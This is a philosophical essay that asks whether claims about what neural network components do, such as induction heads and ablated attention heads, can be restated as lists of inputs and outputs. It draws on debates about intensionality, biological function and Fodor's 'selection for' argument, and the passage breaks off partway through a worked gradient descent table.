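# Whether functional explanations of neural networks can be restated as lists of inputs and outputs

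## Extension, intension and claims about network components

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Its findings are mostly statements about parts and states, for example that one part of a network has the function of copying a word from earlier in the text, or that the network refused a request because some internal state was strong. Philosophers of language have argued about sentences of a similar form for more than a century, and one of their questions also applies here. Someone patient enough could list a network's inputs with the output it returns for each. The question is whether a statement about function contains any information that this list leaves out.

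Some hold that a long enough list contains everything there is to know, and that talk of functions and reasons is a convenient abbreviation for it. Others think the list always leaves something out, since two networks could match on the whole list and still differ in what their parts do. Which view someone takes depends largely on what the list may include, and the terms for stating this precisely come from logic.

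### Descriptions true of the same things

The *extension* of a description is the set of things it is true of. Its *intension* is the condition by which it picks those things out. The standard example is the pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Suppose, as philosophers generally do here, that every animal with a heart has kidneys and vice versa. Then the two descriptions have the same extension (they are *coextensive*), but their intensions differ, because having an organ that pumps blood is a different condition from having organs that filter it. Someone who had only a complete list of these animals could not tell which condition had been used to compile it.

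Logicians have a test for whether this difference matters in a given sentence. Take a true sentence, replace a name or description in it by another that applies to exactly the same things, and see whether the sentence can turn false. Superman, in the comics, is secretly the reporter Clark Kent. If Superman caught Lois Lane, then Clark Kent caught her, whatever she thinks happened. The place before "caught" always passes the substitution test, which makes it an *extensional context*. Searching is different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, Lois is seeking Superman, but it does not seem to follow that she is seeking Clark. A place where the test can fail is an *intensional context*. (A few philosophers think the failure is an illusion and that Lois is seeking Clark without knowing it.)

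"Intensional" with an s is easy to confuse with "intentional" with a t, which describes states of mind directed at something, such as beliefs, hopes and searches. Lois's case involves both, but a sentence can be intensional without involving anyone's state of mind. "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true. Replacing "creature with a heart" with "creature with kidneys" makes the sentence false, since evolution might have produced kidneys in an animal without a heart.

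The verb "need" is a more useful case for thinking about functions. A thirsty man who believes that H2O is rat poison may want water and not want H2O, but he still needs H2O, because what he needs doesn't depend on what he believes. Yet Max, a theatre impresario, may need more singers and not need more dancers, even if everyone who sings also dances and vice versa. Replacing "singers" with "dancers" then turns a true sentence into a false one, though no one in the story is ignorant of anything. So if claims about the function of a network's parts fail the substitution test, it does not follow that the network has beliefs or a point of view.

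### One mapping, several rules

Mathematicians use "function" for any assignment of one output to each input. Interpretability researchers use it for what a part of a network does or is for, so it is safer to call the mathematical object a *mapping*. In set theory, a mapping is its set of input–output pairs, so two mappings with the same pairs are identical.

Russell (1919), in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, described two ways of defining a collection. One can list its members, as in "Brown, Jones, and Robinson", or mention a property they share, as in "the inhabitants of London". He thought the second way more fundamental. Any list can be restated as a property, because only Brown, Jones and Robinson have the property of being Brown or Jones or Robinson. But a property often can't be restated as a list, since nobody can list the members of an infinite collection. He also noted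 that a collection has only one set of members but can always be defined by many different properties.

The first of these points is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to replace rules with lists, because a list of input–output pairs is itself a rule ("look the input up in this table"), and only one of many that give those outputs. The point about infinity matters less, because a language model with a limit on the length of its input can receive only finitely many inputs.

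Church (1941), in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, drew the same distinction for mappings. Functions are treated "in extension" when two rules that accept the same inputs and return the same outputs always count as one mapping. They are treated "in intension" when such rules can count as two mappings because they differ in meaning. Church admitted that the idea of a difference in meaning between rules is vague. It can be made exact relative to a system of notation, but in various ways, so he recognised many degrees of strictness and did not pick one as the true one.

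Different rules can compute the same mapping. For example, one mapping takes two digits, each either 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The sum rule adds the digits and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2. The two-question rule checks whether at least one digit is 1 and whether both are, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, then subtracts the second answer from the first.

| Digits | Sum rule: the sum | Two-question rule: "at least one?", "both?" | Output of either rule |
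|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The rules give the same output on every row but compute it differently. No further row could distinguish them, and neither could a change in circumstances, because arithmetic could not have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives an even shorter example, the rules x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1.

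Mathematicians, following Church, tend to call any difference between rules "intensional". Philosophers of language usually reserve that word for differences that would show up in some possible situation, as with hearts and kidneys. They call a context *hyperintensional* if substituting one description for another can fail even when the two are coextensive in every possible case. Belief is one such context. A 40% chance of getting a job and a 60% chance of not getting it are necessarily the same prospect, but people told the first are more inclined to expect success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) illustrates this with work on framing effects.

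"Because" seems to belong in this class too. The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white, and hardly anyone would accept the reverse, though neither could hold without the other. Timothy Williamson distrusts such judgements. He points out that people just as readily agree that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox, but not that she is a female fox because she is a vixen. He argues that these two sentences cannot differ in truth, since they differ only by an exchange of synonyms, and that the habit of judgement that separates them is therefore unreliable in general. Several critics reply that he is wrong about the psychology. The vixen example still seems to me to show that a feeling of asymmetry is not strong evidence on its own.

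If two rules give the same output for every input, the claim that only one of them is the real explanation of a network must rest on some other difference between them. The obvious place to look for that difference is the working columns of the table, which record the intermediate steps.

### Why Quine and the early Carnap wanted an extensional science

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine hoped to keep sentences that fail the substitution test out of scientific language. According to the most ambitious version of this programme, which Ward states in *The Varieties of Extensionalism*, every such sentence can be translated, without loss of meaning, into a language where every sentence passes. Ward connects this version with the hope that all true theories in the special sciences would eventually reduce to physics.

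The motive was partly practical. As the philosopher Sofia Stein explains, Quine thought that a purely extensional language would let scientists agree on which objects they were talking about. Two people who share no theory of meaning can still check whether two descriptions apply to the same animals. It is much harder to check whether the descriptions mean the same thing, as Church conceded for rules in his remark about vagueness. Carnap gave up the thesis in the late 1930s but remained an empiricist, while Quine kept it. Many metaphysicians later abandoned it, first for tools that distinguish between possible situations and then for hyperintensional ones. Nolan (2014) sketches this history with approval in *Hyperintensional metaphysics*. But the practical motive still applies, because two laboratories that disagree about what a network's parts are for can still compare lists of inputs and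 outputs.

### What researchers claim about the parts of a network

A *neuron* in an artificial network is a unit that combines the numbers it receives into one number, using weights learned in training. That number is the neuron's *activation* on the given input. The activations of a whole layer form a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers often find a direction in this space easier to interpret than any single neuron.

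Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the sequence. At each position, it assigns weights to the available positions and combines information from them using those weights. A *circuit* is a set of transformer parts, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour.

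Researchers interfere with a part of a network to find out what it contributes. In *ablation*, they remove the part's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and look for what the network can no longer do. In *patching*, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes to match. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often infer the roles of components this way. They add that this seems necessary because a task can usually be done by many different algorithms, so success at the task does not show which one a network uses.

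A well-known claim about function concerns induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), summarises the claim as two attention heads cooperating to implement in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Suppose a text has mentioned "Vera Molnar" and the word "Vera" appears again. The first head has already marked each position with the token before it. The second uses those marks to find the position that followed the earlier "Vera", and raises the probability of "Molnar". On this account, the second head's function is to find the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it.

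Research on refusal provides an example of an explanation claim. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a language model's activations can be used to steer it towards or away from refusing a request. The natural reading is that the model refuses because its activations lie far along that direction. Barez and colleagues accept the steering result but warn against concluding that this direction is the only internal representation of refusal, or a complete one. Other, undiscovered structures may also affect refusal.

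### Three lists of cases

Whether a list could replace claims like these depends on what the list contains. Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a model *f* as the study of pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs *x* in a finite test set. These pairs make up the *observed list*. The *complete list* contains the pair for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens, so the complete list, though finite, will never be written out. The *intervention list* contains the complete list and adds the results of setting internal states to chosen values.

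If a tester tries only the first three rows of the two-digit example, "the digits differ" and "at least one digit is 1" are coextensive. But a component whose function is to detect the first doesn't necessarily have the function of detecting the second, so substitution fails. This is ordinary intensionality, as in the example of hearts and kidneys, and the fourth row, where both digits are 1, distinguishes the two descriptions. The same problem arises with a set of test images in which every cat-shaped thing is a cat. Someone who thinks functional explanations can be restated as lists of inputs and outputs can reply that the list was too short.

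That answer is not available for the sum rule and the two-question rule, because they agree on all four rows. If "this component computes its output by the sum rule" is true and the same sentence with the two-question rule is false, then substitution has failed between rules that match on every possible input, and the context is hyperintensional. This verdict depends on comparing one rule with another. "Whatever this component computes" also matches "whether the digits differ" on all four rows, but only because of the weights that training produced, and different training could have made those two descriptions differ.

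Interventions may distinguish the two rules when inputs cannot. If a network that follows the two-question rule receives the digits 1 and 0, forcing its answer to "both?" from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. A network that follows the sum rule need not contain any state with this role. The defender of lists can therefore add interventions to the list, as researchers do when they use causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler model. Critics will say that this includes the mechanism in the list without acknowledging it. The defender can reply that the result is still a list, and at this stage I don't think either side has to concede.

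"The list suffices" can also mean two things. It may mean that no two components could match on every entry and differ in function. Or it may mean, as in the programme Ward describes, that the function claim has no content beyond the list. The first could be true without the second. For example, the four rows determine that the mapping returns 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd, yet a child could memorise all four without having the idea of an odd number. "What a component is for" is also ambiguous. It might mean what the component contributes to the network now or what training retained it for, and none of the three lists contains a record of training.

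## What it means for a component to have a function

The function of the heart is to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but hardly anyone thinks that is its function, even though more or less the same hearts do both. Replacing "pump blood" with "make a thumping noise" therefore makes the first sentence false, which means that the phrase occurs in an intensional context. Philosophers disagree about why the new sentence is false, and their explanations differ on whether any list of cases, however long, would distinguish pumping from thumping.

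In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a plainer way to state claims about function. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he held that "the heart has the function of pumping blood" means just that organisms with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. Anyone with a list of organisms could check that. But the formula also makes heart sounds a function of the heart, since organisms make heart sounds only if they have a heart. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, pointed out that for any effect of a part, some activity or condition of the whole will depend on it, as people's vulnerability to appendicitis depends on the appendix.

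He also made the simpler objection that a part can have a function without being necessary. The function of his left kidney was to remove waste from his blood, but his right kidney could have done that alone. The same applies when researchers ablate parts of a network. If two attention heads do the same job, removing one may change nothing.

### Contribution to a capacity

Cummins's own account starts from something a whole system can do. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in a certain order. Each worker's function is whatever we must mention about that worker to explain the line's output. In general, a component has the *causal role function* of doing F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if it can do F in that system and the analysis adequately explains the capacity for G partly by appeal to the component's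 capacity for F.

The account separates pumping from thumping once someone has chosen a capacity to explain. An explanation of how blood carries oxygen around the body includes the pumping and leaves out the noise. But an explanation of how the circulatory system makes a throbbing sound would have to include the thump. Cummins didn't want to conclude that the heart's function is to thump, so he added that some analyses are worth more than others. An analysis is most useful when the parts do simpler things than the whole, when they do different things from it, and when they must be organised in a complicated way to produce what it does. Explaining a throbbing noise by a throbbing part does poorly on all three criteria. He admitted that the difference is one of degree.

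An induction head can copy "Molnar" when "Vera" reappears in a text that earlier contained "Vera Molnar". Such a head might also, whenever it copies a token, add a small amount to a direction in activation space that nothing later in the network uses. The copying and the unused addition would then occur on exactly the same inputs, so even someone who had recorded the head's activity on every possible input could not tell them apart by when they occur.

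An intervention can separate them. If a researcher erases the idle addition and leaves the rest of the head's output alone, the network's predictions stay the same. If the researcher erases the copying, the network gets worse at continuing repeated phrases. Relative to that capacity, the head's causal role function is to copy. This is good news for someone who thinks a long enough list suffices, because the intervention list contains both results. It doesn't contain the choice of capacity, though, and it doesn't mark one analysis as the explanation. (Whether "explains" is itself sensitive to how people describe things is a further problem.)

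### Why the component is there

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they thump, so pumping is their function. Cummins thought this definition explained very little, since the required sense of "because" needs analysis as much as "function" does.

Later philosophers explained the "because" in terms of a thing's history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) proposes, roughly, that a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and it exists because they did F. Millikan added a clause to this definition for things produced by a device that itself has a function. Karen Neander defended a similar account for biology, in which an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection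 to favour them. Critics objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century, long before the theory of natural selection. Neander replied that the analysis should capture how modern biologists use the term. Millikan was not analysing usage. She compared her definition to the discovery that water is H2O, which people didn't need to know to talk about water.

A function in this historical sense is a *selected-effect function*. The substitution test fails here too, because ancestral hearts could help their owners survive by pumping but, as far as anyone knows, not by thumping. It is harder to say whether selection can favour one of two effects that always occur together. Jerry Fodor denied that it can. Elliott Sober's example of a toy sieve suggests that it can, because the sieve sorts balls by size even when all the small ones are green.

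This account differs from others in how it treats duplicates. Millikan imagined a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, assembled by accident. The double's heart pumps as well as anyone's, but it has no history, so pumping isn't its function. She accepted this result and compared the double's heart to fool's gold. A similar case for networks is a program that fills a file with random numbers and by coincidence produces the weights of a trained language model. The two networks give the same output for every possible input and respond identically to every intervention. If Millikan is right, only the heads in the trained network have functions. No list of inputs, interventions and outputs could show this difference unless it also included the network's history.

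A defender of lists might take this as an objection to the selected-effect account, since a researcher who wants to know how the accidental network continues a repeated phrase would learn the same things from it as from the trained one. Millikan could accept part of this objection, because she distinguished "functions as" from "the function of" and thought Cummins had given a good account of the former. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. Likewise, the accidental network would contain a head that functions as a copier. Much of what interpretability researchers write about components may need only this weaker sense.

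Millikan's historical account of function, which relies on copying, fits training awkwardly, because training usually adjusts one set of weights many times instead of breeding many networks and keeping the best, as natural selection would. But some versions of the account also allow functions to come from feedback-based learning, which stabilises whatever worked. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference abstract from June 2026, names Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Goldstein and Levinstein as philosophers who appeal to this kind of history when they ask what a network's internal states represent. Such views are modelled on an example about frogs. If some activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them to multiply by carrying information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs has the function of carrying that information, and so represents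 flies. Likewise, if training retained an internal state because it carried information about, say, grapefruits, the state has the function of representing grapefruits.

Cummins's best argument against historical accounts seems weaker for networks than for hearts. He denied that natural selection explains why an organism has a given organ, because the organism gets whatever its inherited plan specifies. Mutations change these plans, and selection can only remove the ones that do badly. An animal's success never changes its own plan. Something close to that does happen in training, where the training procedure measures the error in a network's predictions and uses it to change the weights that produced them. An induction head may well exist because earlier states of those same weights copied tokens a little, which reduced the error.

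### What people use the system for

Networks are also artefacts, and most people would say that an artefact such as a can opener gets its function from whoever made it or uses it. An evolutionary history seems unnecessary. Cummins described a stone fragment that fell on an old mosaic when a building collapsed, and local people had used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is the fragment's function, even though nobody put it there to do that.

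A claim about what someone intends can easily become false when one true description of a thing is replaced with another. An engineer who builds a water pump may know that it will make a noise and still not intend the noise. The replacement can matter even when the two descriptions apply in exactly the same possible cases. Someone can order a circuit that reports whether two digits differ without having thought about remainders after division by 2. If function claims simply took their wording from intentions, they would be hyperintensional, but only because of what the customer was thinking, since the two-question circuit and the sum circuit would both satisfy the order.

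Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but they don't intend most of its components to do anything in particular. Induction heads, for example, form during training without anyone designing them. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that components of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

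In reply, the abstract gives the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, so they couldn't have intended it, but they did intend the concrete to withstand the sea. On the abstract's account, this is enough to give the minerals the function of forming those structures. An AI system has a *deployment function* to do G if people design, deploy or use it to do G, and a component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F, even without the beliefs that Hurshman found missing.

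The reply is convincing about the concrete. It also looks very much like Cummins's account, except that the users, rather than the investigator, pick which capacity to explain. That removes the worry about the thumping heart, as long as nobody uses the heart to make noise. For the imaginary induction head, copying is the deployment function and the idle addition isn't, for the same reason as before. But a company that redeploys a chatbot as a translator may change the functions of the model's heads without changing any weights. So deployment functions, like selected-effect functions, can differ between two networks that match on the whole intervention list, in this case because the list doesn't record what people want.

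The argument for defining a component's function by deployment rather than training history is that interpretability researchers mostly want to predict failures and build models that serve people better. Both aims concern how a network is used now, which may have little to do with what training rewarded. This seems to describe a lot of safety research accurately. The argument is less persuasive for someone who studies why a network developed a component, since what users decide later can't have caused the component to appear.

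### Failing to perform a function

A diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump. This statement both ascribes a function to the heart and reports a failure, which a list of inputs and outputs can't do. Suppose an induction head copies the correct token on 97% of the inputs where a phrase repeats and some other token on the remaining 3%. The list records all of these cases the same way, as pairs of inputs and outputs. It fits the description "copies the token that came next, with occasional errors". It also fits "copies the token that came next except on these inputs, where it copies something else", and under that description the head never makes an error. Interventions can't settle which description is right, because they only add more cases of what the head does.

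A defender of lists can supply a second list, with the output the head should have given for each input. A malfunction is then any row where the two lists differ. Engineers reasonably make this comparison whenever they score a model against an answer key. But the first list can't establish that the second is the right one for the head. Something else has to, and much of the dispute about functions is about what that is.

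Cummins's account has the most difficulty here, because it requires a component to be able to perform its function. By that definition, the diseased heart no longer has a function, so it hasn't failed to perform one. This was Millikan's main objection, and she gave the example of a can opener that won't open a can however hard anyone forces it. Cummins had already granted in a footnote that people do say a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't prevent them, but he set this usage aside because it depends on what designers or users intended.

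Some who follow Cummins still try to account for malfunction. In *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, a neuroscience paper, Mace (2025) identifies the purpose of a part of a brain circuit by its role in a larger system, usually the behaving animal, and counts failure to play that role as dysfunction. This is reasonable for a mouse, because we can compare it with many other mice. It's less obvious which behaviour should count as normal for a neural network.

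On the selected-effect account, a component's training history determines which outputs count as correct. If training retained a head because it copied tokens, and later training damages it, copying is still the head's function, though it can no longer do it. The drawback is that this standard may be a bad one. A language model trained to predict human text is rewarded for repeating popular misconceptions, so a component that repeats one when a user asks a factual question is doing what training kept it for.

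People who use the model to answer factual questions would call the same behaviour a fault, and on the deployment account the system as a whole is indeed at fault. It is less clear whether the component is too. A component has a deployment function only if it contributes to the system's purpose, and one that has only ever repeated a misconception may contribute nothing and so have no function to fail at. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* counts components as malfunctioning when they fail to make their "characteristic contribution". That works for a head that usually helps and sometimes doesn't. If a head has stopped helping altogether, we can only identify its characteristic contribution by looking at what it used to do, or at undamaged copies of the same network. Otherwise Millikan's objection to Cummins applies here as well.

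### Attention patterns and ablation

Researchers usually infer a component's function from signs rather than starting with a definition of function. For an attention head, one sign is where its attention goes, and another is what happens when researchers remove it. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether these two signs occur together, using saved copies of three language models from different points in their training.

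Xu first sorted heads by their attention at the end of training. "Previous-token" heads attend mostly to the token just before the current one, and "first-token" heads to the start of the text. Xu assigned heads to these classes using a threshold of 30 for *selectivity*, a head's attention to its usual target relative to its attention to random positions. Xu then went back to earlier copies of each model and removed those same heads by setting their outputs to zero. Xu also removed five random sets of heads of equal size to test whether the chosen heads mattered more than others. The last two columns of the table compare the effect of removing the chosen heads with the average effect of removing a random set, in standard deviations across the five random sets. "Loss" is the model's prediction error, so removing a useful set of heads should lower accuracy and raise loss.

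| Model, training step | Heads removed | Selectivity | Change in accuracy | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 | first-token | 1.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Pythia, 512 | previous-token | 74 | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| OLMo, 1,000 | first-token | 0.6 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| OLMoE, 100,000 | first-token | 29.6 | −6.1 | −0.1 |
| OLMoE, 200,000 | first-token | 187 | −5.8 | −0.1 |

The heads' attention patterns and the effects of removing them diverged in both directions. At step 512, the previous-token heads in Pythia already had a sharp attention pattern, well over the threshold, but the model predicted slightly better without them. At step 1,000, the future first-token heads in OLMo attended less to the first token than to a random position, yet removing them reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads did. The mismatch was milder in the OLMoE rows, where selectivity rose about sixfold between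 the two steps but the harm from removing the heads hardly changed.

Cummins's definition explains some of this. It requires that the component can do F and that its doing F helps to explain what the system can do. Attention patterns are evidence about the first condition, and ablation is evidence about whether the component contributes anything. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. The definition also requires choosing which capacity to explain. That choice makes a large difference in OLMo, where the same removal that hurt accuracy so badly barely affected the loss. Similarly, in a separate test on the finished Pythia model, removing nine heads cut accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% while raising the loss only from 5.955 to 6.005. Those heads contribute to prediction if prediction means putting the right token first, but hardly at all if it means giving good probabilities overall.

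The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because five random sets are too few for a reliable standard deviation. Xu also notes that one very large score elsewhere in the study came partly from random sets that happened to give nearly identical results. Setting a head's output to zero is a crude intervention, because the rest of the network wasn't trained to work without it. Pythia's previous-token heads could also have had substitutes, like Cummins's kidney. Substitutes would explain why removing the heads did no harm, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why it helped, and Xu doesn't know the reason.

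The OLMo result has a different limitation. Xu describes it as function without form, meaning that the first-token heads already had their function before the attention pattern appeared. The ablation shows that those heads were doing something useful at step 1,000, but not that they had the same function then as later. They might have started with a different function and acquired the later one during training.

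Neuroscientists face the same problem. In experiments that Mace discusses, a mouse explored one room and later learned to fear another. While it was learning, researchers switched on cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that had been active in the first room. The mouse then froze when it was returned to the first room, where it had never been shocked. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result, including storing the whole memory, storing part of it, and keeping an index to a memory stored elsewhere. Later researchers made some progress by switching off the dentate gyrus at different stages. They found that mice needed it to acquire the fear, but not to recall it in the original setting. Comparable experiments on OLMo at step 1,000 would have to change particular parts of what the heads pass on and check which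 changes affect the later layers.

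## Selection between properties that always occur together

A leopard frog flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past at the right distance and speed. It can't tell a fly from a bee or a pellet, but where frogs evolved, enough of those things were flies to keep it fed. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, credits Jerry Fodor with first turning this, in 1990, into a problem for philosophers who explain what a mental state is about by its evolutionary history. Suppose, for simplicity, that every fly is a small black dot and every small black dot is a fly. A frog that snaps at flies then eats as well and leaves as many descendants as a frog that snaps at black dots, so selection doesn't seem to determine whether the frog's detector is for flies or for black dots.

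Training data often contain two properties that always occur together, as flies and small dark moving things do in the frog's pond. This is awkward for the selected-effect account, on which a component's function is whatever evolution or training kept it for.

### Fodor's argument about "selection for"

In *Against Darwinism* (2008), Fodor extended the problem from frogs to evolutionary theory in general. He first distinguished "select" from "select for". If someone selects elephants, and elephants live in Africa, then they select things that live in Africa. But someone who selects elephants for their big ears doesn't thereby select them for living in Africa, even if all and only the animals with big ears live there. "Select for" therefore fails the substitution test that "select" passes.

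1. To explain why a population has the traits it has, the theory of natural selection must say which traits there was selection for, and "selection for" creates an intensional context.
2. When two traits are coextensive, whether there was selection for one and not the other depends on what would have happened if the traits had come apart.
3. Only two things could make a claim of that kind true, namely the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or a law about which traits win against which.
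4. Natural selection has no mind, and so no intentions.
5. There are probably no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the rest of the creature and on its surroundings.

Fodor concluded that the theory can't explain why populations have the traits they have.

His example of how a mind would help is a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for price, because she cares about price and would have kept the best sellers even if they had short roots. Natural selection has no preferences, so there is no comparable fact about which property it selects for.

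A law could also determine which of two co-occurring traits was selected for, since laws cover cases that never happen. If big animals always outcompeted small ones, we would know what to expect in a population where size and some accompanying trait occurred separately. But being green helps only against a green background, and being big can make it harder to flee. Fodor accepted that most sciences have laws that hold only when all else is equal. He thought the trouble here was worse because, with plenty of both big and small creatures in the world, he saw no underlying tendency for bigness to help that other factors merely obscure.

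If the argument works, it threatens claims about training too, since engineers' intentions seldom extend to single attention heads.

### Sober's sieve

The best-known counterexample is Elliott Sober's toy sieve, which he described in 1984. In Fodor's version, someone pours a mixture of marbles through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles get through, but the filter obviously sorts by shape. (Sober's original toy had balls of three sizes, each with its own colour.)

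Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, explained the example with two definitions. There is selection *for* a trait in a population if having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. By analogy, the filter carries out selection *of* both round marbles and red marbles, but selection *for* roundness only.

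This gives a different explanation of why the substitution test fails, one that doesn't involve a mind. Being round caused a marble to fall through, and being red did not, although the same marbles are round and red. "Selection for" is intensional because it contains a causal claim about properties, and such claims are intensional. (Someone who treats roundness and redness as two objects might say that the test doesn't apply, because nobody has replaced a name with another name for the same thing.)

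Fodor agreed in a long note that a green round marble would have gone through the filter, and said that the structure of the mechanism makes this true without any law of selection. As Sober pointed out, that gives up the claim that only a mind or a law could select between properties that always occur together. Fodor instead concluded that mechanisms of selection will be as varied as the things that do the selecting, so there can be no general theory of them. That may be right, but it is a much weaker conclusion, because something would still make each claim of selection for a trait true.

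Sober also thought that biology has the generalisations Fodor was looking for, such as R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes a simple case in which a population mates randomly, sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, and parents produce either all sons or all daughters. If males are in the majority, there will be selection for producing daughters. Sober regards this as a mathematical truth, so some people won't call it a law. But it also applies to populations that never existed, and Fodor's argument required laws only to cover such cases.

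Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made the case at greater length in a 2010 book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*, and answered their critics in an update for the paperback. They said it would be preposterous to deny that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes fitness. They objected that natural selection, as Darwin's followers describe it, responds only to correlations between traits and success, and two coextensive traits have the same correlation with success. They also rejected Sober's definition, arguing that if "there was selection for pumping" just means that pumping caused success, then the success pumping caused can't explain the selection for it.

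Neither reply seems strong. Pumping keeps a particular animal alive on a particular day, and the noise doesn't. This can affect which animals have offspring without anything having to work out which of the two was responsible. As for the definition, the theory mainly has to explain why hearts later became common, and that isn't part of what it means for pumping to cause success.

Researchers can also separate linked traits by experiment. Sober suggests asking how animals would fare if we stopped their hearts from pumping but kept the noise, or kept the pumping and muffled the noise. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together. Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* compares this to testing a pigeon that has learned to respond to green triangles. The tester shows it a green shape that isn't a triangle, and then a triangle that isn't green.

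Muffling a heart tests whether the noise contributes to survival, whereas showing a pigeon new shapes tests what the pigeon now responds to. Two pigeons with the same training might respond differently, and their training would then not explain the difference, even if the test measured it perfectly.

### What the sieve does not settle about the frog

Sober's distinction separates causes from properties that merely accompany them. Artiga argues that this doesn't help with the frog, because being a fly, being food and being a dark moving thing were all causes of the frog's success. The frogs would have starved if the dark dots hadn't been flies, or if the flies hadn't been dark, because then the frogs would have missed them.

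Many philosophers have nevertheless tried to use the distinction to pick out one answer, by asking what would have happened if the properties had not occurred together. Frogs would not have evolved a detector for dark dots if the dots had been pellets, and they would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. These philosophers conclude that the detector is for flies.

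The same reasoning can make the detector's function too general. If flies hadn't been food, frogs would have evolved to detect some other food, so perhaps the detector is for food. Goode and Griffiths, whose objection Artiga discusses, added that if food hadn't improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever did. By that reasoning, every detector in every animal would be for "something that improves fitness", which is absurd.

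Artiga adds that these imagined histories depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose that a protein in flies is what feeds frogs. If flies had lacked it, frogs might have switched to other prey that had the protein. But if that prey was poisonous or too fast, frogs might have found it easier to keep catching flies and adapt to digesting them. It is hard to believe that what a frog's detector represents today depends on how fast some other prey would have been.

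He also points out that the two tests work differently. With the filter, we change a marble's colour, keep everything else the same and get the same outcome. With the frog, we also have to imagine a different visual system, so we can no longer use the test to find out what caused the one that real frogs have.

Goode and Griffiths accepted several answers. A neuroanatomist can say that the frog's detector is for moving dark dots, and an ecologist can say that it is for flies. Artiga objects that this makes what a frog represents depend on the interests of whoever studies it. That dependence is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain representation in purely natural terms. It may be acceptable to an interpretability researcher, because Cummins's causal role functions already depend on which capacity someone wants to explain.

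The same difficulty can arise in an image classifier trained on pictures in which, as before, every cat-shaped thing is a cat. The shape causes a certain neuron to activate. A person labeled the picture "cat" because the animal was a cat, and activating the neuron reduced the classifier's error because of that label. Both properties therefore helped keep the neuron's weights as they are. If the neuron later activates for a china cat, Sober's distinction doesn't determine whether that is a mistake.

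### Two inputs that the data never separate

Training by *gradient descent* changes each weight in small steps, in the direction that reduces the error. In a simple illustration with coextensive properties, a model receives two numbers, x and 2x, and the correct output is always 5x. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so its output is w₁·x + w₂·2x. This is correct whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, for example with weights of 5 and 0, 0 and 2.5, or 1 and 2.

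If the model is trained on its squared error, each step changes a weight in proportion to the current error times that weight's input. The second input is always twice the first, so the second weight changes by twice as much. If both weights start at zero, the second stays at twice the first, and the only correct pair with that ratio is 1 and 2. The table shows the calculation for x = 1, where each change is 0.1 times the remaining error times the input.

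| Step | First weight | Second weight | First input contributes | Second input contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
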